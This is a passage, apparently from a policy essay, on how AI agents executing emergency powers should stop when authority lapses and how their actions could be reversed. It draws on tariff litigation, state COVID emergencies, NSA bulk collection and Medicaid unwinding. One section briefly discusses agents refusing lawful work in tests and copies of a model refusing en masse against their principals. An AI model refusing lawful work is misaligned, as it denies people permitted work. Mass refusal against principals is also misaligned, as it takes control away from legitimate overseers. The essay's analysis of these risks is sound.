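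An April rule did the same for the worldwide-tariff emergency until the end of September, according to Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026). In September, *H. Res. 707* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) moved both end dates to March 31, 2026. For the Brazil emergency, it made the fast-track section inapplicable instead of declaring that days did not count. Some Republicans objected, and soon afterwards the House moved the end date up to January 31. In November, two Democratic senators and one Republican wrote to the Speaker asking him to hold votes on the three resolutions the Senate had just passed (Office of Senator Kaine, 2025).

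House leaders tried again on February 10, 2026, at the White House's request, according to Axios' *GOP revolt opens up lane for votes on challenging Trump tariffs* (2026). The text, reproduced on govinfo, would have stopped the count of days for four declarations until July 31. It failed 214 to 217 because three Republicans voted no, as Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026) reported, and the House passed its resolution on Canada the next day. One of the three, Kiley, objected in *Legislative Calendar Days* (2026) to using a procedural rule to "legislate a fiction that a day is not a day".

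The maneuver was probably lawful, like the Democratic majority's similar move over COVID-19 in 2021. *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* states that the Rules Committee may propose departures from procedures set by statute.

These rules prevented votes but did not extend any emergency, so software collecting the tariffs would have received no message from Congress and would have been correct to continue. The House could disrupt automatic expiry more if the expiry date depended on its calendar, as it would under H.R. 3908, the reform bill that counts session days and legislative days. A legislative day lasts until the House adjourns, and none pass while the House is away. An agent could not calculate the deadline from an ordinary calendar and would need a running count from officers of both houses. The majority in each house could also shift the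 deadline, because it controls when that house meets.

Deadlines counted in ordinary days can also be disputed. According to a research report for the U.S. Congress, the Act does not explain how to calculate its deadlines, and the Senate has read a three-day limit in the War Powers Resolution as 72 hours. Legislators may also try to change a count after the fact. *Amending House Resolution 211*, an April 2025 proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have deleted the March rule as if the House had never adopted it. If it had passed, some deadlines that had not begun to run would already have expired. A statute that gives the exact date and time of expiry avoids both problems.

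### The same emergency, declared again

Wisconsin law already came close to the proposed rule for expiry by default. An emergency declared by the governor ends within 60 days unless the legislature extends it by joint resolution, which does not need the governor's signature. Governor Tony Evers declared an emergency over COVID-19 on March 12, 2020, and the legislature let it expire in May. He declared another on July 30. He declared more in September, November and January, citing changes in the pandemic each time. The legislature revoked the last of these on February 4, 2021, and Evers declared a new one later that day.

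Wisconsin law lets a governor act when a public health emergency exists, and nobody disputed in *Fabick v. Evers* (2021) that COVID-19 was one. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the same illness could support only one 60-day emergency without the legislature's consent. Otherwise, according to a passage quoted in the MacIver Institute's *State Supreme Court Ends Evers' Never-Ending Emergency Orders*, a governor could escape the limit through "modest updates" to an order's introductory clauses.

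When the court ruled on March 31, the successive declarations had kept an emergency in place for eight months, and the last one had five days left to run. The court also declared void every order issued under that last emergency, including the statewide mask mandate, according to *Fabick v. Evers*, a briefing by a lawyer for the legislature (Moore, 2021).

An agent enforcing the mandate would have received a new permission from the governor's office about every 60 days, each with a new order number, a new end date and a genuine signature. Surapani and colleagues distinguish between knowing who sent a request and knowing whether the sender had authority to make it. The signature would have shown only who sent the permission.

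Software could treat a declaration as a renewal, and wait for the legislature's approval, whenever it follows a lapse and states the same cause. But the governor writes the stated cause, and could word it differently to avoid the rule. The court conceded that telling a new emergency from an old one "may not always be easy", and a second hurricane or a much deadlier variant of a virus would be hard to classify. A scheme with rising vote thresholds needs a rule like this, because otherwise a president could declare the emergency again and need only a simple majority.

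Michigan had two emergency laws, one from 1976 with a 28-day limit and one from 1945 with no limit. The legislature declined to extend Governor Gretchen Whitmer's COVID-19 emergency at the end of April 2020, so she ended it and declared it again under both laws the same day. On October 2, the Michigan Supreme Court rejected both grounds in *In re Certified Questions From the United States District Court* (2020). According to Miller Johnson's *Michigan Supreme Court Strikes Down Governor Whitmer's COVID Orders* (2020), a summary by the plaintiffs' law firm, the court found that she had no power under the 1976 law after April 30 and that the 1945 law was unconstitutional. The dispute was also partly about when the ruling took effect.

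The Michigan Supreme Court had been answering questions from a federal judge, however, and had not ordered the governor to do anything. Three days later ICLE (2020), a legal education institute, advised lawyers that the decision had "no immediate legal effect" and that her orders remained in force for now. The court issued a further order on October 12, and the next day Page-Gourley (2020), in *Michigan Supreme Court*, reported that the governor's orders had no continuing legal effect. An agent that had to decide on October 7 whether to enforce a business closure could have found respectable legal advice to continue, despite a Supreme Court opinion that supported stopping.

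### A different statute

The Export Administration Act, which let the government control exports of sensitive goods, expired on August 20, 2001. Three days earlier, George W. Bush had declared a national emergency and ordered that the export regulations continue under IEEPA when the Act expired. He cited the Act's expiry as part of the emergency. The same department then ran much the same licensing system on emergency authority for almost 17 years, until Congress passed a permanent replacement in August 2018.

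This was not obviously an evasion, because presidents had filled earlier gaps in the Act the same way, Congress knew about it, and few members wanted uncontrolled exports of military technology. But the practice means that a statute's lapse may change very little.

At midnight, an agent processing export licenses would have received notice that its authority had ended, which it could have worked out from the Act itself. It would also have received notice from the Commerce Department that every rule it applied now rested on IEEPA. Zhu and Wang's rebind would suit this situation, as long as the system checked each action against the new law instead of changing all the labels at once. The two laws differed. For example, IEEPA had lower maximum fines at the time, so a fine that was lawful on Monday could have been too high on Tuesday.

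Checking the agent's permission cannot settle whether the president may substitute one law for another. If Congress wants a lapse to end a policy as well as a particular authority, it has to say so in the statute.

### A ruling on hold

Courts often let a measure continue during an appeal even after finding it unlawful. On May 28, 2025, the Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA. An appeals court put that ruling on hold the next day. On August 29 the appeals court agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but delayed the effect of its judgment so that the government could go to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs on February 20, 2026, almost nine months after the first decision.

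An agent collecting the tariffs would have needed to stop in May, resume a day later, keep collecting after the government lost in court in August, and stop again in February. If it had acted on the August opinion's conclusion, it would have stopped almost six months early. An agent therefore needs to follow the court's formal order, including any stay and the list of people it covers, since a ruling may protect only those who sued. The court clerk could send that order in a standard format. Today it usually reaches an agency through the agency's own lawyers, who advise on what it requires.

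### Who should send the signal

The table shows what each possible issuer would probably have sent in these disputes, assuming that the legislature's clerk reports only votes and expiry dates and that a court reports only its own orders.

| Dispute | President or governor | Legislature's clerk | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| House stops counting days, March 2025 | Continue | No message | No message |
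| Evers declares a new emergency, February 4, 2021 | Continue | Stop | No message until March 31, then stop |
| Export Administration Act expires, August 2001 | Continue under IEEPA | Stop under the Act | No message |
| Trade court rules against tariffs, May 2025 | Continue | No message | Stop, then continue a day later |

An agent that took its renewal signal only from the executive would never have stopped. The executive is the most convenient source of that signal, because it runs the agents and knows first when an emergency is over. But a president who controls the signal can keep the agents running after a failed vote, which would be little better than the current system of annual notices.

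If renewal requires a vote, the clerk is the natural issuer of the signal. American courts already rely on something similar. Under *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), they accept the signatures of the two presiding officers as proof that Congress passed a bill and do not examine the underlying record. This makes the signal clear, but it also makes mistakes hard to challenge. In 2006 the House passed a budget bill in which a Senate clerk had mistakenly changed a limit on certain Medicare payments from 13 months to 36. President George W. Bush signed a version with the 13-month limit, which the House had never passed, and the courts let it stand because the signatures were in order. A mistyped expiry date on an emergency renewal could survive in the same way.

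Courts are the most independent of the three, but they act only when someone sues. In Wisconsin, the ruling took longer than any single state of emergency could legally last.

Requiring several digital keys would spread the risk, but the effect depends heavily on how many are needed. If an agent needs keys from the president, the clerk and a court to continue, any one of them can stop it, including a single trial judge whose ruling might be overturned on appeal. If any two of the three keys are enough, the president and a compliant clerk can overrule a court.

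A better arrangement would give the clerk, the president and the courts different powers. Only the clerk could issue a renewal, after a vote. The president could end the authority early but not extend it. A court could block it, and the same court or a higher one could lift the block. Wisconsin's statute already divides the powers this way. This arrangement would have stopped the agents in Wisconsin on February 4, 2021, because Evers could not have issued a new permission alone. To declare an emergency in the first place, the president would need a short-lived, single-use key, and someone else would have to decide whether a later emergency was really new.

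### Agents that judge the law themselves

Another approach relies less on the signal. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for tell them not to. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and will break the law for them. Its argument is strongest for government. A president who wants to do something unlawful today needs many officials to go along, and some will refuse, resign or tell a court. If AI agents replace those officials and follow every order, that check disappears. The article also proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights.

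An agent like this could help when someone tampers with the signal. If the agency's director tells it to keep freezing accounts under an order that a final judgment has struck down, it should refuse even though its credential still works.

Contested cases are much harder. Three of the seven Wisconsin justices would have ruled for Evers, so a legally competent agent might have reached either answer. Individual officials disagree, so a wrong refusal by one seldom stops a whole program. But ten thousand copies of one model would probably all refuse together, and the outcome would depend on how a private company had trained it. An agent that accepted the view of the government's lawyers would avoid that problem but would be a weak check on the government.

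Agents can also refuse lawful work, as some models did in Santos-Grueiro's tests. It seems sensible to let an agent refuse on its own only in clear cases, such as a passed expiry date or a final judgment, and to have it report doubtful cases to a person outside the agency.

### Law in machine-readable form

In *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues proposed putting legal authority into a form that software can check. They point out that existing protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone had validly granted that authority. In their design, an independent registry ties each agent to an identified person or organization. A "smart legal instrument", a legal document that software can evaluate, sets the terms on which the agent may act. The system checks those terms when the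 agent acts, and the terms can include a clause that applies the statutes, regulations and court decisions in force at that moment.

This is attractive for emergency work because one update could reach every agency. If Congress did not renew an authority, a single change to the registry would cause every agent relying on that authority to fail its next check. The instrument would also record the statute authorizing each account freeze, so officials would not have to work this out later.

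But somebody still has to decide what is in force. On February 5, 2021, an official updating such a system for Wisconsin could have entered the legislature's revocation, Evers's new declaration or both. That choice would have settled the question for every agent in the state eight weeks before the court ruled. A government that appointed the registry's staff could regain the control over agents that the clerk's key was meant to take away. Translating statutes into code also requires choices that a legislature may not have made, such as whether "three days" means 72 hours.

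Blycha and colleagues list drafting among the limits of their design, and registry governance and empirical validation among the open questions. Until someone tests the design on a real legal dispute, it is best thought of as a way to distribute a decision quickly once a legitimate body has made it.

### When the signal is missing or disputed

If the issuers disagree or the signal does not arrive, the software must either stop (fail closed) or continue (fail open). Failing closed prevents a government from gaining time by creating confusion. In Wisconsin, it would have removed the advantage of declaring a new emergency and waiting for a court to rule.

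It can also cut people off from help by accident. In the government shutdown of late 2025, a lapse in funding interrupted food assistance for about 42 million people. A federal judge ordered full payment, and several states began paying almost at once. A Supreme Court justice paused the order that night, and the next day the Agriculture Department told states to undo the payments. The lapse concerned money rather than emergency authority, but a relief program that stopped at every disputed sign that its authority had lapsed could face the same confusion.

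A lapse also gives a minority leverage, as the shutdown showed. Senate Democrats withheld the votes needed to end a filibuster because they wanted to extend health insurance subsidies. Rising vote thresholds would let smaller groups do the same. A group of senators could demand more for preventing a hard stop if the stop would do more harm, which is a reason to keep ordinary aid out of emergency authority.

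An override is the obvious remedy, but its scope tends to grow. Federal law forbids most unpaid government work during a funding lapse, with an exception for emergencies involving human life or property. During the shutdown of 2018 and 2019, the Trump administration reversed the earlier position that the IRS could not pay refunds during a shutdown, and called tens of thousands of its employees back to work. Officials will usually find a good reason to keep a popular program going, and if the president can choose which stops to override, the president again decides when authority ends.

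A transition period set in advance leaves less to discretion. Congress used one when it ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of American telephone records, probably the best-known case of a government computer system stopping on a date set by statute. The NSA collected the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not their content, under section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which was due to expire at the end of May 31, 2015. In early May, a federal appeals court held that section 215 did not authorize the program but let it continue while Congress debated.

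The Senate missed the deadline. The NSA had begun shutting down its system several hours early because it could not do so instantly at midnight. On June 2 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection, but only after 180 days. The Act did not explicitly allow the NSA to restart the program in the meantime. Judge Michael Mosman of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court inferred from the delay that it could, and on June 29 he let collection resume, disagreeing with the appeals court about section 215.

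In November another federal judge ordered the NSA to stop collecting the records of one lawyer and his firm. The government argued that it could not quickly filter out one customer without shutting down the whole program. An appeals court blocked the order a day after it was issued, and bulk collection ended on schedule at the end of the month.

The system stopped on time on both occasions, though in the months between it went through a disputed restart and a stayed court order. It was a single program with human operators, under intense public scrutiny, and its replacement was ready. Under the replacement, telephone companies kept the records and the NSA requested particular ones. A sanctions agency dealing with hundreds of banks and without a replacement law would find it harder to stop on time.

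The 180 days worked better than an override would have because Congress chose the length and no official could extend it. An emergency statute could likewise set a period for each kind of action. For example, new freezes and detentions might stop at once, while relief payments already approved continued for 60 days. The software could then block any action the statute did not allow to continue. If the statute also allowed an override, it could limit officials to one use of 72 hours and require that the name of the official who used it be published. A government that needed longer would have to go back to the legislature.

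## Undoing emergency measures at scale

After every AI agent working under a lapsed authority has stopped, accounts may still be frozen and the government may still hold money it collected. Whether it has to undo these actions depends largely on why the authority ended. US law usually lets past actions stand when a valid emergency ends, and normally requires reversal only when the authority never existed.

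### What survives a valid emergency

When Congress or the president ends a national emergency, the saving clause in the National Emergencies Act (50 U.S.C. § 1622) preserves unfinished proceedings, cases based on earlier conduct, and rights, duties and penalties that arose before the end date. If a company breaks a sanctions order in March and the president ends the emergency in June, the government can still pursue the company in September. A company that paid a fine in April can't get it back.

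The saving clause applies to emergencies that Congress or the president ends. A separate subsection covers expiry on the anniversary and has no saving clause. Courts would probably reach the same result there, since the expiry of a power doesn't normally make its earlier use unlawful. The gap has hardly mattered, because only about five emergencies seem to have expired that way. If every emergency expired by default, Congress would need to specify what happens to earlier actions.

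Under an exception in section 1706 of IEEPA, the president may keep a freeze on property owned by a foreign country or its nationals after the emergency ends, if the president finds this necessary because of claims involving that country or its nationals. For example, Americans whose property a foreign government seized may hope to collect from its frozen assets. Congress would not have needed this exception if the saving clause kept every freeze in force, so other freezes presumably lose their legal basis when the emergency ends.

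Automatic reversal would therefore change the law as well as enforce it. An agent that lifted every freeze as soon as the emergency lapsed would override the president's power under section 1706, and one that refunded every fine would give up money the government may lawfully keep. Full reversal could also hurt the people an emergency measure had helped. If an agent had paid disaster relief under a valid emergency, reversing the payments would mean taking back money that families had already spent.

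A statute could distinguish continuing effects from completed ones. Freezes and travel bans would end when the emergency authority ends, while fines, purchases and relief payments would stand. The reform bill H.R. 3908 would partly do this by returning uncommitted money and terminating emergency contracts.

When a court finds that the government never had the authority to act, a saving clause has no valid action to protect. Florida had made businesses pay an unlawful liquor tax before they could challenge it. In *McKesson Corp. v. Division of Alcoholic Beverages* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the state had to offer a real remedy for the past payments.

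In October 2025, the Senate voted to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. If the House had agreed and Congress had overridden a veto, the tariffs would have stopped, but importers would probably not have recovered what they had already paid. The Supreme Court's ruling against the tariffs four months later made large refunds possible, going back to the first tariffs of February 2025.

### The tariff ruling

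In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, on February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the statute "contains no reference to tariffs or duties" (quoted in The Deep Dive, *US Begins Processing $166 Billion in Tariff Refunds*, 2026). The holding was about what the statute allows, although some news reports called the tariffs unconstitutional. Congress could still authorize similar tariffs by passing a law.

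The opinion gave no instructions on refunds, according to Patently-O's *Forthwith, Part II* (2026). That left the question to the US Court of International Trade, where Judge Richard Eaton hears all the refund cases. On March 4, in *Atmus Filtration, Inc. v. United States* (2026), he ordered Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that collects tariffs, to recalculate the duties of every importer that had paid, including those that had not sued. Two days later he suspended the requirement to comply immediately so that CBP could build software for the job.

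The government had repeatedly promised during the litigation to refund the tariffs if it lost. According to Reason (2026), that promise was crucial to the government's argument that appeals courts should let it keep collecting the tariffs while the case was pending, and the courts agreed. Reason put the cost of delaying repayment at about $700 million a month in interest.

A promise of automatic reversal could help a government keep a disputed emergency measure in place. Judges who decide whether to put a ruling on hold consider, among other things, whether anyone can repair the harm later, so a government whose AI agents could supposedly undo their own work would have a stronger case for letting the measure continue. Before accepting such a promise, a court should probably ask for a demonstration on real cases and a commitment to repay people who did not sue.

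### How the refund system works

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) keeps a record of each shipment, called an entry, that lists the goods, their value and a code for each kind of duty. The IEEPA tariffs had their own codes. The importer pays an estimated duty when the goods arrive, and CBP usually makes the final calculation, called liquidation, about ten months later. CBP can redo that calculation for a limited time, which is called reliquidation.

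CBP's refund system is called Consolidated Administration and Processing of Entries, or CAPE. It opened on April 20, 2026, and CBP's *Consolidated Administration and Processing of Entries (CAPE) for IEEPA Refunds* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The importer or its customs broker uploads a list of up to 9,999 entry numbers. The software checks that the file is readable and that the filer has the right to claim for those entries.
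2. The software checks each entry. It rejects those that have no IEEPA code, are too old or belong to an excluded category, and carries on with the others.
3. It removes the IEEPA codes and recalculates the duty as if the IEEPA tariffs had never applied. The result is a new version of the entry.
4. The refund is the difference between what the importer paid and what the new version requires, plus interest.
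5. If CBP had not yet liquidated the entry, it generally does so 45 days after accepting the claim, which leaves time for staff to review it. It reliquidates other entries on the next business day.
6. CBP subtracts any unpaid customs bills, combines the importer's refunds and sends them to the Treasury, which pays them electronically. The process usually takes 60 to 90 days.

Suppose a shop imported $40,000 of kitchenware from China in August 2025. It paid a 5 percent ordinary duty, a 25 percent tariff under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, and two IEEPA tariffs.

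| Charge | Rate | Paid in August 2025 | Due after recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary duty | 5% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Section 301 tariff | 25% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| IEEPA tariff over fentanyl | 20% | $8,000 | $0 |
| Worldwide IEEPA tariff | 10% | $4,000 | $0 |
| Total | 60% | $24,000 | $12,000 |

The shop gets $12,000 back. If the government held the money for ten and a half months, it owes another $630 at an assumed simple interest rate of 6 percent. If the shop also has an unpaid customs bill of $400, the government deducts that and pays $12,230. The section 301 tariff stays because it rests on a different law. The *International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEPPA) Tariff Refunds Fact Sheet* from the Office of Rep. Castro lists it among the duties that the refunds do not cover.

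### The claims that failed

The government collected more than $166 billion in tariffs on over 53 million entries, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). GHY's *CBP Launches CAPE for IEEPA Duty Refunds* (2026) reports that by September 11, 2026, CBP had accepted claims worth about $134.7 billion, including interest, and sent about $122 billion of that to the Treasury for payment. The $122 billion is about 73 percent of the amount collected, but because it includes interest, the share of the tariffs repaid is slightly lower.

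About 30 percent of the 286,044 lists importers and brokers had uploaded failed the first check, usually because the filer did not match the entries, an entry number was wrong or the file did not follow the template. Filers can correct these mistakes and resubmit. At the next check, CAPE accepted 27.2 million entries and rejected 6.1 million, or about 18 percent. Two of the main reasons for rejection were that the entry had no IEEPA code or was already on an earlier list. Because of those duplicates, the rejection rate is not the share of importers who lost their refunds.

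Entries too old for CAPE to accept were a more serious problem. CBP can reliquidate an entry on its own authority only within 90 days of liquidation, and CAPE stopped accepting entries 80 days after liquidation. Entries from the first weeks of the tariffs would normally have been liquidated in December 2025, and their 90 days would have run out in March, before CAPE opened. Diaz Trade Law pointed out that importers could not fix some of the rejections by resubmitting.

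CBP had the records and software to change the old entries but no longer had the authority to do so. Similarly, an agent could not lift a freeze after its permission to undo it had expired. In September 2026, members of Congress complained that some importers had missed the deadline because CBP had not approved their accounts in time.

In July, Eaton supplied the missing authority for importers that had sued. His orders directed CBP to reliquidate certain old entries, and Morgan Lewis expected them to provide relief across about 3,700 lawsuits (*Reliquidation and Relief*, 2026). CBP planned to process these entries in a third phase of CAPE but postponed it in August to add checks that would "ensure no other duty adjustments are made", according to MLex's *US customs says tariff refund Phase 3 delayed* (2026). For example, if an old entry listed goods under the wrong ordinary tariff code,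 software that recalculated everything from scratch could change a final charge unrelated to the emergency.

The delay seems sensible, since the court had ordered CBP to undo only the IEEPA tariffs. Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase* reported that the third phase opened on October 6 and that CBP cleared nearly 16 million more imports in just over two weeks. With the 27.2 million entries accepted by September, the total is about 43 million of the 53 million.

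### Importers that did not sue

By September, CAPE had accepted about half of the entries, which accounted for roughly four-fifths of the money, so the unpaid half consisted mostly of smaller payments. *American importers are one step closer to receiving $166 billion* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in November that thousands of importers were still waiting, including small businesses and people who had bought goods online. Some had run into technical errors or filed the wrong paperwork. Others had imported through a larger company, which had the right to claim because it was the official importer.

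Bramwell (2026), in *'We're Left Behind.' Some Small Businesses Not Expecting Trump Tariff Refunds*, reported that some small-business owners had given up on tariff refunds, blaming a complicated application and rules that favored direct importers and large companies. Even successful claims could stall before payment. In September, CBP was holding 20,184 refunds, worth about $1.3 billion, because it had no bank details for the recipients.

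Eaton certified a nationwide class of importers in *Freestyle World* on October 8. The plaintiffs' lawyers called this a step toward refunds for "all importers, not just those with the means to file suit" (Lieff Cabraser, *Plaintiffs in IEEPA Tariffs Class Action Issue Statement on Certification*, 2026). In November they asked the court to order repayment to all of the more than 330,000 importers, whether or not they had sued. The question was still open in early December, with the government's response due by December 9.

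The government is also appealing the earlier orders. Its lawyers argue that Eaton overstepped his authority by ordering refunds for companies that had not gone to court, according to ABC News' *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026). They rely on *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), in which the Supreme Court restricted orders that protect people who are not part of a case. The importers reply that the trade court has nationwide jurisdiction over trade law, as Law360's *Cos. Say Trade Court Can Issue Nationwide Tariff Refunds* reported.

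*CASA* left class actions available, so most importers could get the same refunds through the class certified in October even if the government wins its appeal. But importers can't safely wait for both disputes to end, because they have two years to sue and, according to Troutman Pepper Locke, the first deadlines fall in February 2027.

The government's position on lawsuits is hard to reconcile with its promises to refund the tariffs, although its legal argument may still be right. As a result, two importers who paid the same unlawful tariff on the same day can currently be treated differently because only one of them hired a lawyer. An emergency statute could avoid this by ordering refunds for everyone whose payment appears in the government's records.

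### How much reached consumers

The refund goes to the official importer, regardless of who bore the cost. If the shop in the example had recovered $7,000 of its $12,000 by raising prices, it would still receive the full $12,000, and its customers would have no claim on CBP. Bisaha (2026), in *Businesses are getting tariff refunds. Why aren't consumers getting their cut?*, found that most of the money was going to businesses and that many consumers might never get anything.

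Some of the tariff refund money reaches consumers, according to CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs*, but nobody seems to have published a total. A delivery company that billed a customer $38 for the tariff on a parcel can match the refund to that customer. A supermarket that added 40 cents to the price of coffee has no record of how much each shopper paid because of the tariff, and it may pass the refund on only if competition forces it to. Talking Points Memo's *Foreign Companies Have Netted Millions in Tariff Refunds* (2026) reported that foreign companies that acted as importers also receive refunds, with interest paid by American taxpayers.

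CAPE could never have directed refunds to those who bore the cost of the tariffs, because the entries show only what importers paid. To do that, Congress would have needed a rule for estimating how much of the tariff each business had passed on. Such a rule would be slow and contentious to apply, and for most goods the estimate would be a guess. Refunds also come too late for businesses that closed while waiting for them.

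### Fixed rules instead of AI

CAPE is ordinary rule-based software. It checks codes and dates, subtracts one number from another and passes the result to people who can review it. So the largest recent reversal of a US emergency measure suggests that a government can undo millions of actions without AI if it recorded all of them in the same format. It is not evidence that AI agents can undo their own actions.

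AI would not have removed the main obstacles either. A more capable system could have helped small importers find their entry numbers and correct their files. But it could not have given CBP the authority to change an entry after 90 days, or settled whether the court could order refunds for companies that had not sued.

Outsiders can also check fixed rules. Anyone with the entry and the tariff schedule can confirm that the shop should get $12,000 before interest. An AI agent that decided each refund by judgment might treat identical entries differently, and an importer would find it harder to show that the agent had made a mistake. An agency could use AI to read messy documents and suggest which actions to undo, and leave the calculation and payment to simpler software.

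Tariffs are unusually easy to reverse, though, because each one is a percentage of a recorded value and money is easy to return. An AI agent enforcing sanctions might write to a bank, cancel an export license and add a firm to a watch list that other agencies copy. Those actions would share no code that software could find and remove.

### Medicaid after the pandemic

The end of pandemic protections in Medicaid shows what can go wrong when officials have to review each person's circumstances. Medicaid is public health insurance for people with low incomes, which the states run and partly pay for. In March 2020 Congress offered states extra money if they kept everyone enrolled until the COVID-19 public health emergency ended. Enrollment in Medicaid and the related children's program grew from about 71 million to about 94 million.

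In December 2022 Congress separated Medicaid's pandemic protection against disenrollment from the public health emergency and set March 31, 2023, as its last day. States then had about 14 months to check whether each enrollee still qualified. The National Emergencies Act did not govern the protection's end, because the protection was a condition on federal funding that had depended on a declaration under public health law. But this is one of the few cases in which governments had to reverse an emergency policy for tens of millions of people.

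States had removed at least 25 million people from Medicaid by September 2024, according to the health research organization KFF, and renewed coverage for more than 56 million. About 69 percent of those who lost coverage did so for procedural reasons, such as not returning a form or because the state had sent it to an old address. Some of them no longer qualified and may have ignored the form for that reason, but the states had not established that they were ineligible. In a KFF survey in early 2024, nearly half of the people who had lost coverage were back on Medicaid, and almost a quarter were uninsured.

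States working under the same federal deadline had very different outcomes. Montana removed about 57 percent of the people whose cases it completed, and North Carolina removed about 12 percent. The two states' populations and policies differed, so software and procedures don't explain the whole gap.

Federal rules required states to try to renew each person's coverage using data they already had, such as wage records, before sending a form. About three in five successful renewals happened this way. But in about thirty states, the software assessed eligibility for the household as a whole instead of for each person. Suppose a mother earned slightly too much to qualify, but her son qualified because the income limit for children is higher. The system should have renewed the son's coverage automatically. Instead it sent the household a form, and if the mother did not return it, both lost coverage.

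In August 2023, federal officials told the states to stop such removals and restore the coverage. Nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, were due to regain it. Because the software had made the same mistake every time, officials could describe the error precisely and states could search their records for everyone affected. Errors by an AI agent that judged each case separately might be more scattered and harder to find. Copies of one model could also share a mistake that nobody had described as a rule.

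An importer that does nothing gets no tariff refund, and a family that did nothing during the Medicaid reviews could lose its insurance. In both cases, the government often had records that could have settled the matter without any action by the importer or family. CBP's entries show which importers paid under the IEEPA codes, and the wage data showed that many of the children still qualified.

The results of automatic reversal would therefore depend heavily on what happens to people who do not respond. Where records show that the government owes somebody money, it could pay without waiting for a claim. Where ending a measure would take away a benefit and the records are unclear, it could continue the benefit until a person had reviewed the case. This would cost more, some payments would go to the wrong account, and some people would keep insurance they were no longer entitled to. The Medicaid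 protection was expensive, and Congress had reasons to want the reviews finished. Still, correcting a few months of mistaken coverage is easier than identifying, a year later, the children who went without a doctor.

### Compensating transactions

Database researchers developed a general method for undoing long tasks in the 1980s. A database normally treats a task as a single transaction, so either all of it takes effect or none of it does. To guarantee this, it may lock the records involved until the task finishes, which is impractical if the task lasts hours. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long task into short steps, each of which takes effect at once and releases its locks.

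For each step, the programmer writes a second step that undoes it, called a compensating transaction. (This is a form of reversal, despite the name, and is different from paying someone compensation.) If the steps are T₁, T₂ and so on up to Tₙ, and the compensating transactions are C₁, C₂ and so on, the system guarantees one of two outcomes:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ  (the task finishes)

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁  (the task stops after step j, and the system undoes the steps in reverse order)

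Suppose an AI agent enforcing sanctions freezes a firm's account, moves the $300,000 in it to a holding account, and then cancels the firm's standing order for payroll. To undo this, the agent should reverse the steps from last to first, restoring the standing order, returning the money and then lifting the freeze. If it lifted the freeze before returning the money, any payments the firm tried to make would fail because the account would be empty.

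A compensating transaction reverses one change to a record while keeping the valid changes made since. Suppose an airline has sold 80 seats, a customer books another, and ten more people then book, bringing the count to 91. If the first customer cancels, the system should subtract one, leaving 90. Restoring the old count of 80 would erase ten valid bookings. Similarly, if a customer of the firm paid $20,000 into its account during the freeze, the agent should add the $300,000 to the current balance. CAPE likewise removes the emergency tariff from the current entry and leaves the other charges alone, and CBP delayed the third phase to make sure of this for the older entries.

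Emergency measures would need more than Garcia-Molina and Salem's scheme provides. In a saga, the system no longer needs the compensating transactions once the last step succeeds. An emergency freeze on a bank account may be complete within a minute and need undoing two years later. Every step, including the last, therefore needs a compensating transaction, and the agency has to keep them all working until the reversal period ends. By the time the freeze is reversed, the bank may have changed its software or closed the account, so a person has to handle any compensating transactions that fail.

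The agency also needs to keep records during the emergency rather than afterwards, showing which authority the agent used for each step, what it changed and by how much, and the order of the steps. The agent should record each step before taking it and confirm the result afterwards. If it moved the $300,000 and crashed before making a record, the firm's money would be in a holding account with nothing to show whose it was. If it had recorded the planned transfer first, a person or program could see that the money might have moved and check with the bank.

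## Emergency actions that cannot be undone

A compensating transaction works only if a later step can restore what the first one changed. A bank can put $300,000 back into an account, but the government cannot bring back a person who died in custody. An agency that promises automatic reversal therefore has to sort its actions before taking them. For each one, it should ask whether anyone could restore the earlier situation, what that would cost, and who might come to rely on the change.

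| Group | What the government can do after a lapse | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Put things back at a tolerable cost | Permissions, entries in records, money it still holds |
| Compensable only | Pay for the loss or offer another remedy | A bankrupt firm, a farm sold in a hurry, months in detention |
| Beyond remedy | Nothing that makes up for the loss | Death, a disclosed secret, a missed election |

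Elections are a borderline case. New York stopped a primary on September 11, 2001, and held it again two weeks later, so voters lost little. But someone in detention on polling day can't cast the missed vote later. If the detentions changed the result, the winner may hold office for months before a court hears the case.

An action can also change groups over time, as the freeze on the importing firm's account did when the firm went bankrupt.

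### Japanese American internment

In February 1942 Franklin Roosevelt authorized the army to exclude people from military areas. The army used that power to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them US citizens, from the West Coast and hold them in camps. Many had about a week to sell or store what they owned.

The army lifted the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in January 1945, and people could legally go home. Many had no home, farm or shop to go back to because other people had bought the property, often cheaply, and had been living or working there for three years.

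In a 1948 law, Congress first offered to pay for property that families lost through the internment. Families filed more than 26,000 claims for a total of $148 million, and the government paid $37 million, or 25 cents on the dollar, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *30 Years Ago* (2018). Some claims failed for lack of evidence, because the tax authorities had destroyed the detainees' records or families had lost their papers while moving between their homes and the camps.

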